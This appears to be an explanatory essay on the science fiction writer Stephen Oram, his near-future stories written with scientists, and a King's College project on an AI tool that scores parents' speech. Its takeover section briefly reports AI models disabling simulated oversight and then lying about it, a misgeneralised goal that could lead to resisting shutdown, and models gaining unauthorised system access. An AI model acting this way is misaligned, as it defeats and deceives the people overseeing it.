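# Stephen Oram on near-future fiction as a tool for technology foresight and public debate

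## Stephen Oram, Virtual Futures and his first work with scientists

Stephen Oram is a British science fiction writer who sets his stories in the near future and writes many of them with scientists. He has published three novels and three collections of short stories. In 2016 he became author in residence at Virtual Futures, a London organisation that brings academics, technologists and artists together to debate technology, and he later ran its fiction evenings. He has since worked with research laboratories, especially at King's College London, on stories meant to get people talking about a technology before it reaches their daily lives.

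Near-future fiction is set a few years to a few decades ahead, in a world the reader still recognises. That world still has call centres and police officers, along with one or two machines that are not yet on sale. Applied science fiction is written or used for a practical purpose, such as shaping how engineers develop a technology or how the public discusses it. Much of Oram's work is both, but a near-future thriller written purely to entertain is not applied, and a laboratory could commission applied fiction set in the year 3000.

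People who use fiction in this way usually say they are doing foresight, not prediction. A prediction is a statement that a particular thing will happen, such as rain on Saturday afternoon. Foresight is the structured exploration of several possible futures in order to act better now. Someone planning a garden party for that Saturday can practise it without an opinion about the weather, by asking what would go wrong in rain, in a heatwave, or if twice as many guests came, and then borrowing a large tent. It is harder to tell afterwards whether the planning was good than whether a forecast was right, and most claims for fiction as foresight are difficult to assess for the same reason.

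Technology assessment is a more formal study of a technology's likely effects on society, meant to inform decisions about it. Specialists advising a parliament or a ministry typically carry it out. A short story cannot replace it, because the writer follows a few characters through one imagined outcome and does not estimate how likely that outcome is.

Oram is wary of prediction. Justin Richards asked him for some predictions in an interview for BCS, the British professional body for computing. The interview is undated, but Oram gave it after his first collection came out in 2017 and before his work at King's began, so it records his early views. He admitted to "slightly avoiding your question", then offered a guess he would not put money on, that automation would arrive together with a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and that getting there would be very difficult.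 He was interested in whether elected governments or the companies that owned the machines would hold power in such a world, which he called "a prediction of a problem".

### From programming to fiction

Oram started out in computing. He told Richards he was probably one of the first trainee programmers at GEC, a large British electrical and engineering company, where he had thirteen seconds of processor time a week on the mainframe. He would run his punched cards, spend a couple of days working out what had happened, and then return for another brief run. He drifted away from computing through various jobs and ended up in the civil service. According to Miles Beyond the Page's podcast interview page, *Stephen Oram*, his last post there was at the Department for Education, where he headed policy on strategy and innovation for education after age sixteen.

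His first novel, *Quantum Confessions* (2014), takes place after a propaganda war between believers in absolute truth and believers in relative truth, which has left most people unable to believe anything. In *Fluence* (2015), corporations run a near-future London and a person's social rating decides their job, their home and their friends. His third novel, *We Are Not Anonymous* (2025), follows activists in a flooded England split into three countries as they fight the leader of a technological elite. Between the second and third novels he published three short story collections, *Eating Robots* (2017), *Biohacked & Begging* (2019) and *Extracting Humanity* (2023). The last includes stories from his projects with scientists, according to FUTURES Podcast's *Applied Science Fiction w/ Stephen Oram*. He has also co-edited four anthologies and written for SciFutures, a firm of "sci-fi prototypers".

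He had not planned on short stories. They came out of Virtual Futures.

### How he joined Virtual Futures

Virtual Futures began as a conference at the University of Warwick in May 1994, when a group of philosophers set out to make sense of the early internet. Its own history, *Conferences*, records nearly a hundred speakers at the 1995 meeting, on subjects from chaos theory and nanotechnology to plastic surgery and hacking. Its nickname was the "Glastonbury of cyberculture", after the music festival. A third conference followed in 1996, and the event was revived at Warwick in 2011. Virtual Futures is now a community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that serve a public benefit, and its director is Luke Robert Mason. Its main events have been the London "salons", evenings of talks and debate. Virtual Futures' *Salons* shows that those held between 2015 and 2019 covered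 many subjects, including artificial intelligence, brain stimulation, virtual reality, artificial limbs and genetic modification.

Oram met Mason at Greenbelt, a British festival, where Mason spoke on a panel about human enhancement that Oram had put together. Mason then invited him to a salon on sex robots, held at a Soho venue on 3 November 2015. The discussion, transcribed in Virtual Futures' *Fucking Machines*, was both bawdy and quite serious. Kate Devlin, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, argued against a campaign to stop the development of such robots. The futurologist Ian Pearson forecast that people would soon feel a partner's pleasure through a direct link to the nervous system. Dan O'Hara, a literature lecturer who later edited anthologies with Oram, said that people can rarely have conversations like this one and that art gives them "a playground, a laboratory" for trying out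 the ideas.

Two remarks stayed with Oram, who recalled them in DDS Reviews' *Author in Residence at Virtual Futures* (2016). The first came from a woman in the audience, who said that she liked chatting people up and that a robot programmed to say yes would take away the delight. The second was that robots truly able to choose would be very unlikely to want sex with a human. Afterwards he wrote "S{T}IMULATION", about a woman's first visit to a club where customers can "try before you touch". He said the story was much more about experiencing sex from the other person's point of view than about the equipment.

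He sent it to Mason to check that he had the technology right. Mason liked it enough to make him author in residence.

Oram's job was to write a new story for each salon and read it aloud between the panel's debate and the audience's questions, to give people a concrete case to argue about. He told DDS Reviews that each story took about three weeks. Once he knew the theme and the speakers, he did his research, tried the idea out on Mason, wrote a draft, gave it to test readers and rewrote it. For a salon on electrical brain stimulation, he set "Everyday Stims" in a call centre, where workers receive tokens to boost whichever brain functions make them better at the job, rather than choosing the more obvious character of a professor or doctor raising their IQ. For one on artificial limbs, he wrote "Loans for Limbs", a story about debt in a world where replacing a healthy limb with an enhanced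 one has become normal but expensive.

### The Near-Future Fictions evenings

In *Virtual Futures*, written for the British Science Fiction Association's magazine *Vector*, Wallace (2018) reported that the readings were so well received that science fiction got its own night, with Oram as curator. Wallace is not a neutral source, since he also contributed a story to the series. The Kurzweil Library's *Near-Future Fictions Vol. 01* (2017) carried the announcement of the first evening in February 2017, and ten more themes followed by 2019, including work, war, infection and reproduction. Virtual Futures stated in *Near-Future Fictions* that the aim was to reassert science fiction as "a tool for criticising, interrogating, and navigating possible tomorrows".

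For the opening night, the organisers wanted stories that offered an alternative to the technology elite's preaching about its own products. They borrowed a line from the American science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not the automobile. They also promised stories that "predict the future of infection", so their publicity separated foresight from prediction less clearly than definitions do. But Pohl's aim is close to what Oram does, which is to take the invention as given and look for the trouble it causes once everybody has one.

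Virtual Futures' *Interrogating the Future* lists some authors who were not professional writers, including a clinical research fellow from Oxford, a doctoral student in computer science and Christine Aicardi, a social scientist at King's College London who became Oram's main academic partner. Oram read "Pumped Up Presidents".

Virtual Futures devoted some evenings to robots and automation. At one in 2017, the writers addressed Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two duties. Virtual Futures' *Laws Don't Apply* lists the guest as Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London who had just joined the AI company DeepMind. Oram contributed "The Never Ending Nanobot Nectar". A later evening covered software that makes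 decisions. Virtual Futures' *Autonomous Agents* criticised institutions for rapidly building algorithms into their core work although the programs' reasoning remained obscure and many of their biases came from the people who wrote them. The programme that night included Oram's "The Potential" and "Golem" by SIBYL, billed as an "AI-antihuman".

*Near Future Fictions* (Wallace, 2018) gives the fullest account of an event, describing "Post-Brain", held on 15 May 2018, story by story. Alexander Vladimirov of London Brain Hackers, a group that experiments with home-made brain stimulators, gave the opening talk with one of the devices attached to his head. He explained that such a device can be as simple as a nine-volt battery and two electrodes. He warned of addiction, political manipulation and marketing aimed straight at the brain. He expected that people would eventually link their brains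 into a shared sphere of thought, and that the Singularity, the point at which technological change is supposed to run beyond human control, would come in 2044.

That prediction came with a year attached, while Oram's story that evening, "Cracked", started from much the same linked minds but gave no date. The narrator has belonged to a "unified sentience", found everyone else's thoughts a tedious noise, and hacked a way out. But its members have been genetically modified to deteriorate without physical contact, so the narrator now sits on a street corner begging passers-by for a touch. A listener can consider what someone might lose by leaving without believing that minds will be linked by 2044, or ever. However, Oram invented the need for touch, and nothing in Vladimirov's talk, as Wallace reports it, implied that linked brains would require it, so a listener could easily come away worried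 about the wrong thing.

O'Hara, Tom Ward and Oram edited the first anthology from the series, published in 2019. Its eighteen stories feature killer voice-controlled speakers and AIs with mental health disorders. A second volume, *Vital Signals*, followed in 2022 with thirty stories in two hundred pages. SFcrowsnest's reviewer thought the stories in *Vital Signals* were significant for their implications, and also found them "generally unpleasant".

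### What reading aloud did to the stories

A reading slot at these events lasted five minutes, or ten at most. That is about 750 to 1,500 words at an ordinary speaking pace, and it set the length of Oram's stories. He told Richards that a writer cannot build a world in that space as a novelist can. There is room for a situation and a person, and the listener has to recognise the rest without help, which is a practical reason for staying in the near future. The format also suited him because he had kept wanting to put new technologies into his novels but realised they would swamp them. Now each technology could have its own story, and he liked hearing directly what an audience thought. He kept writing at this length after the residency. The publisher's description of *Biohacked & Begging*, reproduced on the Alliance of Independent Authors' *Stephen Oram* page, refers to "ten-minute" stories.

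Oram calls himself an optimist about people and technology and was surprised at how pessimistic readers found some of the stories. He told Richards he had been trying to write more positive ones but found it difficult in such short pieces: "where is the tension?" A story of a thousand words needs something to go wrong quickly. A run of bleak stories may therefore reflect their length as much as any judgement about the technology, and anyone using them to explore a range of futures has to correct for that.

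### Bristol and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre

At first Oram got his science from reading, videos and anyone who would talk to him. Virtual Futures gave him regular access to speakers. He then began going to see the work in person, and his first well-documented visit was to the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in September 2016.

The invitation came from the Foresight Lab of the Human Brain Project, a large neuroscience and computing programme funded by the European Union. The Foresight Lab's social scientists studied what the programme's research might mean for society, and wanted to see whether fiction could start a conversation between roboticists and the public. They took three writers, Oram, Allen Ashley and Jule Owen, around the laboratory for an afternoon, where the roboticist Alan Winfield showed them round. In *Three stories about Robot Stories*, Winfield (2017) recalls a similar, earlier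 project in which scientists submitted ideas and writers picked from them; his own became a story by Lucy Caldwell. This time the writers looked around, talked to the researchers and had a month to write about whatever had caught their attention. They then presented the stories at the 2016 Bristol literature festival, with Winfield and two colleagues on the panel afterwards. Oram, Ashley and Owen (2017) published all three as an e-book, *Science & Science Fiction*, in which Aicardi admits that the organisers "really did not know what to expect".

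A robot that eats caught Oram's attention. The laboratory had developed microbial fuel cells, in which microbes break down organic matter and produce electricity. The University of Bristol reports that a robot fitted with them, EcoBot II, ran for twelve days on dead flies. In "Eating Robots", an elderly woman depends on a household robot that can digest organic matter, and she has become deeply attached to it. The robot goes out by itself and eats the neighbour's robot. A police officer investigates, and the authorities seem likely to switch the machine off and reprogram it. The woman has to choose between the officer and her robot, and she tells the robot to eat the officer.

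A device powered by flies is very far from one that can swallow a policeman, so the story has no value as a forecast of robotics. The woman is more plausible. The robot acts on her order rather than turning on humanity, and she gives that order because she is lonely and the robot is hers. People already grow attached to machines, and that does not depend on progress in fuel cells.

Oram also told Richards about a glove he had come across in Bristol that lets a surgeon control a tiny mechanical hand inside a patient's body. He thought it was brilliant, but it led him to ask who would get such treatment, and whether they would have to pay for it or have a right to it. He said he had written some of his stories to start that conversation "before it's too late".

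Oram's other early collaboration was with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, but he gave no details about it. He said that scientists in general showed him the current state of a technology and what they were struggling with. They also acted as a sounding board that, he hoped, kept him "on the right side of... reality". By then he was about to start at King's College London, where he wanted to find out how far science fiction could help scientists explain the state of their work, mostly to one another.

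## What Oram says near-future fiction can do

Oram had worked with scientists for several years before he explained in print why stories could help them. In *What responsibilities does a speculative fiction writer have*, the abstract of a June conference talk, Oram (2022) asked whether his stories influence researchers, the public and so the future, "if at all". In *Futures*, the editorial he wrote that December as guest editor of *Vector*, he answered that they do.

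Oram starts by observing that journalists, scientists and the public already use fiction to picture the future. He draws on a 2013 working paper by Caroline Bassett, Ed Steinmueller and Georgina Voss for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, to explain how this could matter. Very occasionally, a writer imagines a device and somebody builds it. More often, stories affect how people discuss and regulate a technology, or inspire particular groups, such as hackers or the military. Oram says that reading the articles in his own issue of *Vector* persuaded him, but the issue was about using fiction in this way, so its articles were likely to favour the idea.

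### Whether the car is worth the traffic jam

In his remark about predicting the traffic jam, Pohl expected writers to foresee a machine's consequences. Oram goes further and wants science fiction to help people discuss "whether the car is worth the traffic jam". People will answer differently depending on whether they live beside the new road or use it to visit their mother. Oram quotes David Birch, a specialist in digital money who took part in the project 22 Ideas About the Future. Birch said its stories were less about how future money would work than about "what it would do to us and our relationships".

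To decide whether a car is worth the jam, though, people need some idea of how likely the jam is and how long they would sit in it, and a story can't provide either. Oram replies that predictions need not be accurate to encourage useful debate, and he is right that inaccurate ones can start it. "Everyday Stims" can lead call-centre staff to ask whether an employer may require brain stimulation, even if nobody ever sells the device. But a union negotiating over a real stimulator would have to find out whether it works and what it does to people after five years, because Oram made those parts up.

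Oram also says readers should get a sense of the possibilities from a wide range of stories rather than treat any single story as a prediction.

### Bias, delegation and who decides

Most of Oram's worries about AI concern ordinary institutions. He told Richards that people were probably unknowingly building bias into machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. He also wondered then whether AI could remove existing bias from bureaucracy. By 2022 he was warning that AI could entrench prejudice so deeply that "we cease to see it". Policing shows how this might happen. A program trained on old arrest records sends officers back to the same streets. They find crime there because that is where they are looking, and the new records seem to prove the program right.

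In Oram's "Poisoning Prejudice" (2023), a resident exploits this dependence on data. According to Walton's summary in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), the protagonist tirelessly uploads pictures of local petty crime to manipulate the police into giving the area more resources.

Oram also asks how far people will continue to hand decisions to technology. In the editorial, Oram suggests that they do so mainly because they believe it is more rational than they are, and hence more accurate. Some evidence for this comes from a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks. In the experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if they had a favourable attitude to AI, which fits Oram's view. They were also less likely to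 do so when a correction took extra effort. This is a separate problem, because teaching people that machines make mistakes will not help much if they have only thirty seconds for each case.

Oram also asks who makes the decisions about a technology. He told Richards that this question was central to his interest, along with how people could understand enough to "enter the debate properly about their own future". The editorial applies the same question to fiction projects. Oram points out that only some people have the time to discuss the future and are invited to do so, and he expects those with power to resist sharing it. He quotes the researcher Andrew Merrie, who says that calling an idea implausible is often a way of excluding people from the conversation.

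### "The Thrown-Away Things"

"The Thrown-Away Things", from Oram's first collection, combines several of these concerns in one home, where everyday objects connected to the internet take revenge on their uncaring owners. Oram explained to Richards that each object is harmless on its own, but that putting them together causes trouble because the people who wrote their code never expected them to interact.

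A simpler household than Oram's shows how this can work. Suppose a smoke alarm unlocks the front door so that everyone can get out, and a toaster starts when its owner sends it a message from work. An inspector who tested them separately would pass both, but when they are in the same kitchen, anyone who can message the toaster can burn some bread, which sets off the alarm and unlocks the door.

Unplanned connections have already caused real trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a misconfigured security test connected AI models to the open internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

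Oram also wanted to ask what manufacturers' faster and faster upgrades mean for the things people discard. This second idea introduces the revenge, which makes the story less useful as a warning. The toaster in the example above needs no grudge, but Oram told Richards that his objects take revenge by "using their algorithms and the criteria that they're given", which combines a realistic cause with a fanciful one. Some readers will conclude that somebody ought to test household devices in combination, while others will remember resentful appliances, a small domestic version of the robot uprising he would later complain about.

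Writers find it difficult to keep motives out of stories about machines. Walton discusses Peter Watts's "Malak", in which Watts states plainly that an autonomous weapon feels nothing and has no self-awareness. But as the plot develops, Watts describes the weapon with words such as "hesitated", and it starts to seem like a person.

### Robot takeover and mundane harm

Oram argues that science fiction tends to dwell on robots "taking over and killing us all", when the mundane aspects of AI are more likely to have serious consequences for society. The evidence for his claim about science fiction is much better than the evidence for his claim about AI.

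Walton looked at about ten years of short science fiction and found that most writers were still asking twentieth-century questions, such as whether a machine can feel or will rebel. Few had written about machine learning as it exists, though Walton lists "Poisoning Prejudice" and the television series *Black Mirror* among the exceptions. Walton argues that an uprising is a poor model for biased decisions, surveillance or the environmental impact of training AI, because none of these involves a machine rebelling. This is a critic's reading rather than a count, and Walton also co-wrote the editorial that ran alongside Oram's in *Vector*, but the essay names dozens of stories and the pattern across them is clear.

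Oram offers no evidence for the claim about the world. His 2022 abstract also makes the danger easy to dismiss by describing it as an AI that becomes sentient, takes over and wipes out humanity. The researchers who worry about losing control of AI do not base that worry on sentience. They worry about misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities that could lead to a loss of control, such as deception and evading oversight, and defines them purely by what a system does, without assuming that it is conscious.

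In one of the report's examples, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, an explanation that doesn't assume the agent had feelings. The fear is that a much more capable system with a wrong goal might resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching the goal. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve something "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.

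Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Some think human extinction is plausible, and others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded nineteen studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade rates the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to dismiss the risk, but also not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

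Oram could fairly cite the second half of that advice, because attention is limited and bias in software is already well documented. But the amount of fiction about a danger does not show how big it is. Astronomers are right to track asteroids, for example, even though there are plenty of disaster films about them.

His two categories also overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control to AI as a form of loss of control, alongside systems that actively undermine it. A government might lose control without any hostile robots if it gradually stopped checking its software's decisions and then found that it could no longer do without the software. This would be an extreme case of the delegation that worries Oram.

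A safety researcher could therefore reject Oram's ranking of the risks but still share his irritation with the fiction. A reader who has learned from novels that the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious would see nothing to worry about in the agent that missed the coin.

### Accuracy, entertainment and a defence laboratory

If stories do influence the future, a writer has some responsibility for getting things right. But fiction's main purpose is to entertain, and Oram admits that sticking to the most probable future can make a story dull. He calls this a dilemma because a gripping story might also help bring about a future nobody wants.

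The editorial settles on a compromise in which a story should be accurate "to an extent" and avoid sensationalism, but still be attractive enough that people don't ignore it. Oram wants to "warn and inspire, but not demoralise". He does not say which facts a writer may bend, and his own stories suggest that this matters a good deal. A writer can probably take more liberties with the technology itself than with its drawbacks for people. The robot's appetite in "Eating Robots" does little harm, but a listener deciding whether linked minds are a good idea would rely on the invented need for touch in "Cracked".

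Oram faced this question in practice when the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, an agency funded by Britain's Ministry of Defence, approached him after a talk. The laboratory was involved in a fiction project with the writer Allen Stroud. Oram describes his politics as naturally anarchist, with decisions starting in local communities, so the commission was not an obvious fit for him. He could see reasons to take part, but also the argument that any contact would taint him. He asked others whether to trust the laboratory and talked to its principal anthropologist.

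Oram's belief that fiction has an effect made it harder to decide whether to join the project, because he had to ask whether he would be helping Britain to come out on top in a conflict or helping to avoid one. He joined, and wrote that he thought this was right but was "keeping a close eye" on the project, though he did not say what would make him leave.

Oram has also moved away from warnings over the years. The publisher of his *Eating Robots* (2017) described it as thirty stories "always with a word of warning". In TwinsUK's *In conversation with Stephen Oram*, a 2026 interview for a twin study at King's College London, he calls his newer approach "thrutopic". A thrutopic story shows people on the way to something better, rather than already there as in a utopia. His example is "My Vagus Proxy", which imagines governments using research on the link between the gut and mental health to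 improve people's well-being. He wanted to reverse "a debilitating sense of doom" about the environment, both physical and mental.

The approach also helps with Oram's old problem of short hopeful stories lacking tension, because people working towards a goal meet obstacles. But a hopeful story can mislead as easily as a frightening one. Oram says the science in "My Vagus Proxy", which he worked on with a researcher, is solid. That supports the connection between gut and mind, but does not make a government more likely to use it well.

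### Four ways to put a story to work

In *Apply Science Fiction Here*, the other editorial in Oram's issue of *Vector*, Walton and Levontin are much less confident than Oram is in his. They describe four ways fiction might be put to practical use and find a serious weakness in each.

The most familiar use of near-future fiction is to model a possible future. A writer starts with a plausible premise and works out what follows, including effects two or three steps away, such as Pohl's traffic jam. Walton and Levontin see no reason to think that writers are good at this. Even a writer who refuses to predict the future has to predict what would happen if, say, everyone owned a car, and know which of these questions can be answered reliably. Walton and Levontin argue that writers more often illustrate a future somebody else has chosen, which makes people give that future more weight and strengthens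 their existing biases. Militaries have hired writers to make experts' scenarios more poignant, which is one good reason for Oram to keep watching his defence project.

Many science fiction writers deny that they predict anything. Walton and Levontin quote Ursula K. Le Guin, who wrote that science fiction "is not predictive; it is descriptive", and Cory Doctorow, who said that very good writers may "manage to predict the present". Doctorow's "The Brave Little Toaster" (2011) made fun of that year's hype about internet-connected appliances. Fifteen years later, he recalled it in his newsletter, Pluralistic, when companies were demonstrating home appliances with built-in AI language models. If science fiction describes the present, "The Thrown-Away Things" is about how much people throw away now.

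This protects fiction from the charge of failed forecasting, but it leaves Oram with a problem, because a laboratory cannot learn much about what its invention may do later from a story that only describes the present. Doctorow also offers a solution. In a line that Walton and Levontin quote in a footnote, he says that made-up stories let people "mentally rehearse" their responses to different outcomes. Rehearsal is useful even if the outcome never happens, as with a fire drill. But choosing which outcomes to rehearse requires a view of what is likely, so foresight still needs some prediction, though less than forecasting does.

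Fiction might instead change people's shared sense of what is normal or possible. A far-fetched story such as Oram's fable *Brain Fruit* could do this as well as any careful extrapolation. In the fable, according to Miles Beyond the Page, a bee, a bug, a brain fruit and a group of droids find common ground. Walton and Levontin object that falling in love, moving abroad or losing someone also changes how a person sees the world. They think nobody has yet made a convincing case that fiction does this more reliably than such experiences.

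Third, stories may give people words and ideas for thinking about something new, as William Gibson's did with "cyberspace". But writers have little control over this, because very few invented words catch on outside science fiction, and those that do often change their meaning. Walton and Levontin quote Oram's remark that science fiction does not always warn about the right things, and add that a misleading story could lead people to misdirect resources.

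Oram is most attracted to the fourth approach, in which activists use fiction in campaigns that already have some means of bringing about change. Walton and Levontin's main example is adrienne maree brown, who drew on Octavia Butler's novels in her work as an organiser. They admire her book *Emergent Strategy* but find that its lessons lose their context outside the novels. Butler's characters act in particular circumstances, but an organiser cannot tell from a maxim such as "Trust the people" when to be careful. Despite Oram's preference for this approach, most of the partners he describes are scientists, universities and technology specialists, and few are activists.

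Walton and Levontin also consider a harsher view, that writers have an interest in promoting the power of writing, and that everyone tries applied science fiction once and nobody uses it again. They think this goes "a little too far". Oram's experience is some evidence against it, because experts have often returned to the projects he and Aicardi have run, though this is not a measurement of the projects' effect.

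### Whether reading many stories corrects the bias

Oram's advice to read widely is his best answer to the charge that a vivid story strengthens bias. A reader may overestimate the danger of a robot that eats a policeman simply because it is easy to picture. A second story, in which the same robot keeps its owner alive through a hard winter, would make the first look like one possibility among several. Oram told Richards that he might write "flip sides" to the stories in *Eating Robots*, which would be more optimistic or more pessimistic versions. By comparing the two versions of a story, a reader could see which assumption had turned a good outcome into a bad one.

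Reading more stories helps less, because stories from the same genre tend to share a bias. Those written for a five-minute slot tend to show things going wrong. Stories can also share a factual mistake. Walton's example is Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL", in which an AI holds the complete text of everything its makers fed it. Real language models generally don't store all their training text, but many people believe they do, and reading ten more stories like Hewitt's would only strengthen that belief.

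The advice works best when an editor chooses stories that conflict with one another and the writers start from different assumptions. Oram wants projects to include people who rarely get to discuss the future, mostly because he thinks this is fair. These people are also the most likely to notice consequences of a technology that the regular writers have missed.

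## How a story is written with scientists

Oram's longest project involving other people in the writing ran at King's College London from 2021 to 2024. The researchers hoped to build an AI tool that would score recordings of parents talking about their children, to help predict which children might develop mental health problems. Oram wrote two short stories about futures in which such a tool is in everyday use. In *Anticipating sociotechnical and ethical challenges of future digital mental health technologies* (2026), Aicardi, Oram and colleagues give the fullest account of how he works, though they are describing their own method and clearly favour it.

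Christine Aicardi organised the fiction. According to King's College London's *Christine Aicardi*, she trained as an engineer and worked for many years in the technology industry before taking a doctorate in science and technology studies, which examines how research and society affect each other. She then joined the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab. Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues recall in *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project’s Foresight Lab 2013-2020* that the lab's social scientists at first wrote short fictional scenes to start discussion at a seminar on future medicine in October 2014. Later they worked with professional writers, and Aicardi and Oram have run projects together since 2016.

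At King's, Aicardi was a co-investigator on both grants that funded the research, and Oram was a freelance contractor. The scientific team had eight other members, whose backgrounds ranged from child psychiatry to speech processing.

### The Five Minute Speech Sample

Expressed emotion is the type and intensity of emotion that a carer shows when speaking about a relative. Researchers began studying it in the 1960s in adults with schizophrenia, whose risk of relapse was related to how their parents spoke about them. According to Mirheidari (2022), they first measured it in long face-to-face interviews, then turned to the Five Minute Speech Sample to save time. An interviewer asks a parent what their child is like and records the answer for five minutes, and a trained rater then scores it. In the King's project, the negativity scale ran from 0 (none) to 5 (open hostility).

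Scoring takes skill because the words alone can mislead. Zoë Firth, a research assistant on the project, gives an example in Inspire the Mind's *We Need to Talk About Expressed Emotion*. A parent who calls a daughter "a right little madam" sounds harsh, but may not be if the parent has just called her funny and sweet and is laughing about what happens when she doesn't get a lolly before bed. A rater may have to transcribe a recording or replay it several times. This can take hours, so a busy GP clinic could not do it for every family.

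The team therefore wanted software that could transcribe and score a recording almost immediately, and at least as well as a person, so that clinicians could offer support before a child became ill. Firth, Cummins and colleagues explain in *Developing an AI-driven tool to analyse expressed emotion in parental speech* that the team used 240 recordings from a long-running study in England and Wales, in which mothers talked about their ten-year-old twins.

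A high score for negativity does not show that a parent has caused a child's problems. Firth points out that a child who is already struggling may draw more negative remarks from a parent, and that genes or poverty may affect both. A clinic could still use the score to find families who need help, but a mother who learned her score might well take it as an accusation.

The team also had to consult patients, carers and the public during the research, a process health researchers call patient and public involvement. This was difficult because no clinic had the tool yet. Firth explained in the National Children's Bureau's *A.I. analysis of ‘expressed emotion’* that the tool's clinical uses were "still quite abstract", so the team asked Oram for stories that would show people what living with it might be like.

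### Six interviews and three workshops

Aicardi and Oram began by jointly interviewing six members of the scientific team. Each interview started with ordinary social science questions about the person's background, role, hopes for the project and likely obstacles. Oram then presented a set of possible characters, including an educational psychologist, a police officer or judge, an employer who gets hold of a job applicant's childhood score, and three generations of a family. The grandfather was included to add a male perspective, since all the recordings were of mothers. His daughter was a young mother coping with the result of her own childhood assessment.

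Oram asked the researchers how the tool might affect these people if it succeeded by the researchers' own definition, and whether he should add anyone. A speech engineer who has just listed poor sound quality as an obstacle might not think of employers until one appears among the characters.

In the interviews, the team as a whole also described the tool as a response to a crisis in child psychiatry, which was short of time, money and staff. They said clinicians often decided which children to see first on subjective grounds, partly because there were no agreed diagnostic standards and partly because of their own biases. The tool might not be ideal, but the researchers would welcome it if it made things even slightly better.

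By the time of the workshops, Oram had settled on two ideas, one about a clinician's practice and the other about a big family gathering. Two workshops were for clinicians in child and adolescent mental health. They started with newspaper articles and discussed the use of AI to diagnose or predict mental illness, then imagined a day at work ten to twenty years ahead. Only after that, Aicardi and Oram told them about the speech tool and asked how it would fit into that day, who would use it and whom it would affect most. This order was sensible because people who hear about an invention first tend to imagine a future built around it.

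The third workshop was for young people from a McPin Foundation network who were keen to take part in mental health research. They wrote their own stories about a family birthday party ten to twenty years from now. A younger relative is applying to join the police, and the application asks whether an automated system has ever found them likely to develop mental health problems. The participants worked out the place, characters, mood and message, and shared their ideas as they went.

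None of the three workshops was for parents, although the tool would score their speech. The original plan, given in Heidi Christensen's *Five Minute Speech Segments*, was to hold workshops for parents, teachers, social workers and policymakers, as well as clinicians and young people, at the beginning and end of the project. Firth and colleagues list parents among the people the team consulted before the stories were written, but Aicardi and colleagues mention only clinicians and young people at this stage. Parents attended later workshops, where they could discuss the mothers in the stories but had little chance to shape those characters. Aicardi and Oram say they have repeatedly found it extremely difficult to involve marginalised or vulnerable groups early on.

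### From snippets to two stories

Oram looked through this material for "snippets", single remarks or ideas that could give him a hook for a story, whereas a social scientist would normally search all of it systematically for recurring themes. He had told Richards, in *A glimpse into the future*, that he usually starts with a technology, asks what it would look like in daily life, and then asks "How messy might that get?" The snippets gave him other people's answers to that last question.

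Firth, Aicardi and colleagues (2025) summarise both plots in *Technology matters*. In "A Mother's Nightmare", a mother undergoes the speech assessment to get support for her daughter. The clinician has mixed feelings about the AI tool, which Aicardi and colleagues trace to several remarks in the researchers' interviews that Oram combined with remarks from the clinicians' workshops. These mixed feelings fit what the researchers had said about an overstretched service, because a clinician with too many patients has a good reason to use a tool without entirely trusting it.

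In "Standard Deviations", a young mother has to disclose her childhood risk score to apply for a job. A remark by one of the scientists suggested how strange and annoying it might feel to learn as a young adult that your parents had given speech samples so that a machine could assess your future mental health. The police application in Oram's story seems headed for rejection, but the young people at the McPin workshop thought of a policy under which a prediction of mental illness would help applicants from certain minority groups get the job. This makes the score harder to judge, because the person who resents it may also benefit from it.

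Planners using scenario building, a common foresight method, would have used the same material differently. They look for trends and "drivers", the forces behind change, and combine them into a few structured accounts of the future. For the speech tool, they might choose waiting times and privacy law as the drivers, let each improve or worsen, and describe the four resulting futures. An annoyed daughter would probably not appear in any of them, because her annoyance is neither a trend nor a driver.

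But nobody can check Oram's choice of snippets the way a second planner could check whether the drivers were well chosen. He may give one striking comment more weight than something every clinician said. Aicardi and colleagues also reconstructed the links afterwards, and admit they cannot tell when the researchers' shared view of the tool became clear to Oram or how it influenced him. The stories are therefore poor evidence of what clinicians or young people generally think. They are better at preserving an unusual idea, such as the helpful diagnosis, which a count of common themes could easily have left out.

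Collecting the material and writing the two stories took nearly a year, and Aicardi and colleagues consider this slow pace a key part of the method.

### The rules and the reasons for them

Aicardi and Oram followed a few rules from their earlier projects. The stories could take no more than ten minutes to read, so that Oram could read them aloud in public and leave time for discussion.

The scientists could check whether a story was scientifically plausible, but Oram had the final say over the text. Aicardi and colleagues do not explain this division, but there are two likely reasons for it. Oram told TwinsUK that access to scientists lets a writer understand "what's really happening, not just what's reported", and scientists who could cut scenes might remove criticism of their own work. Under this division, a researcher could tell Oram that the software analyses voices, not faces, but could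 not make him remove the employer from the story.

The stories also could not be very dark or very rosy. Aicardi and colleagues explain that scientists might refuse to share a stage with the author of a story that put them off, and that both Oram, as a writer, and Aicardi, as a social scientist, found grey areas more interesting.

### Several authors and different timetables

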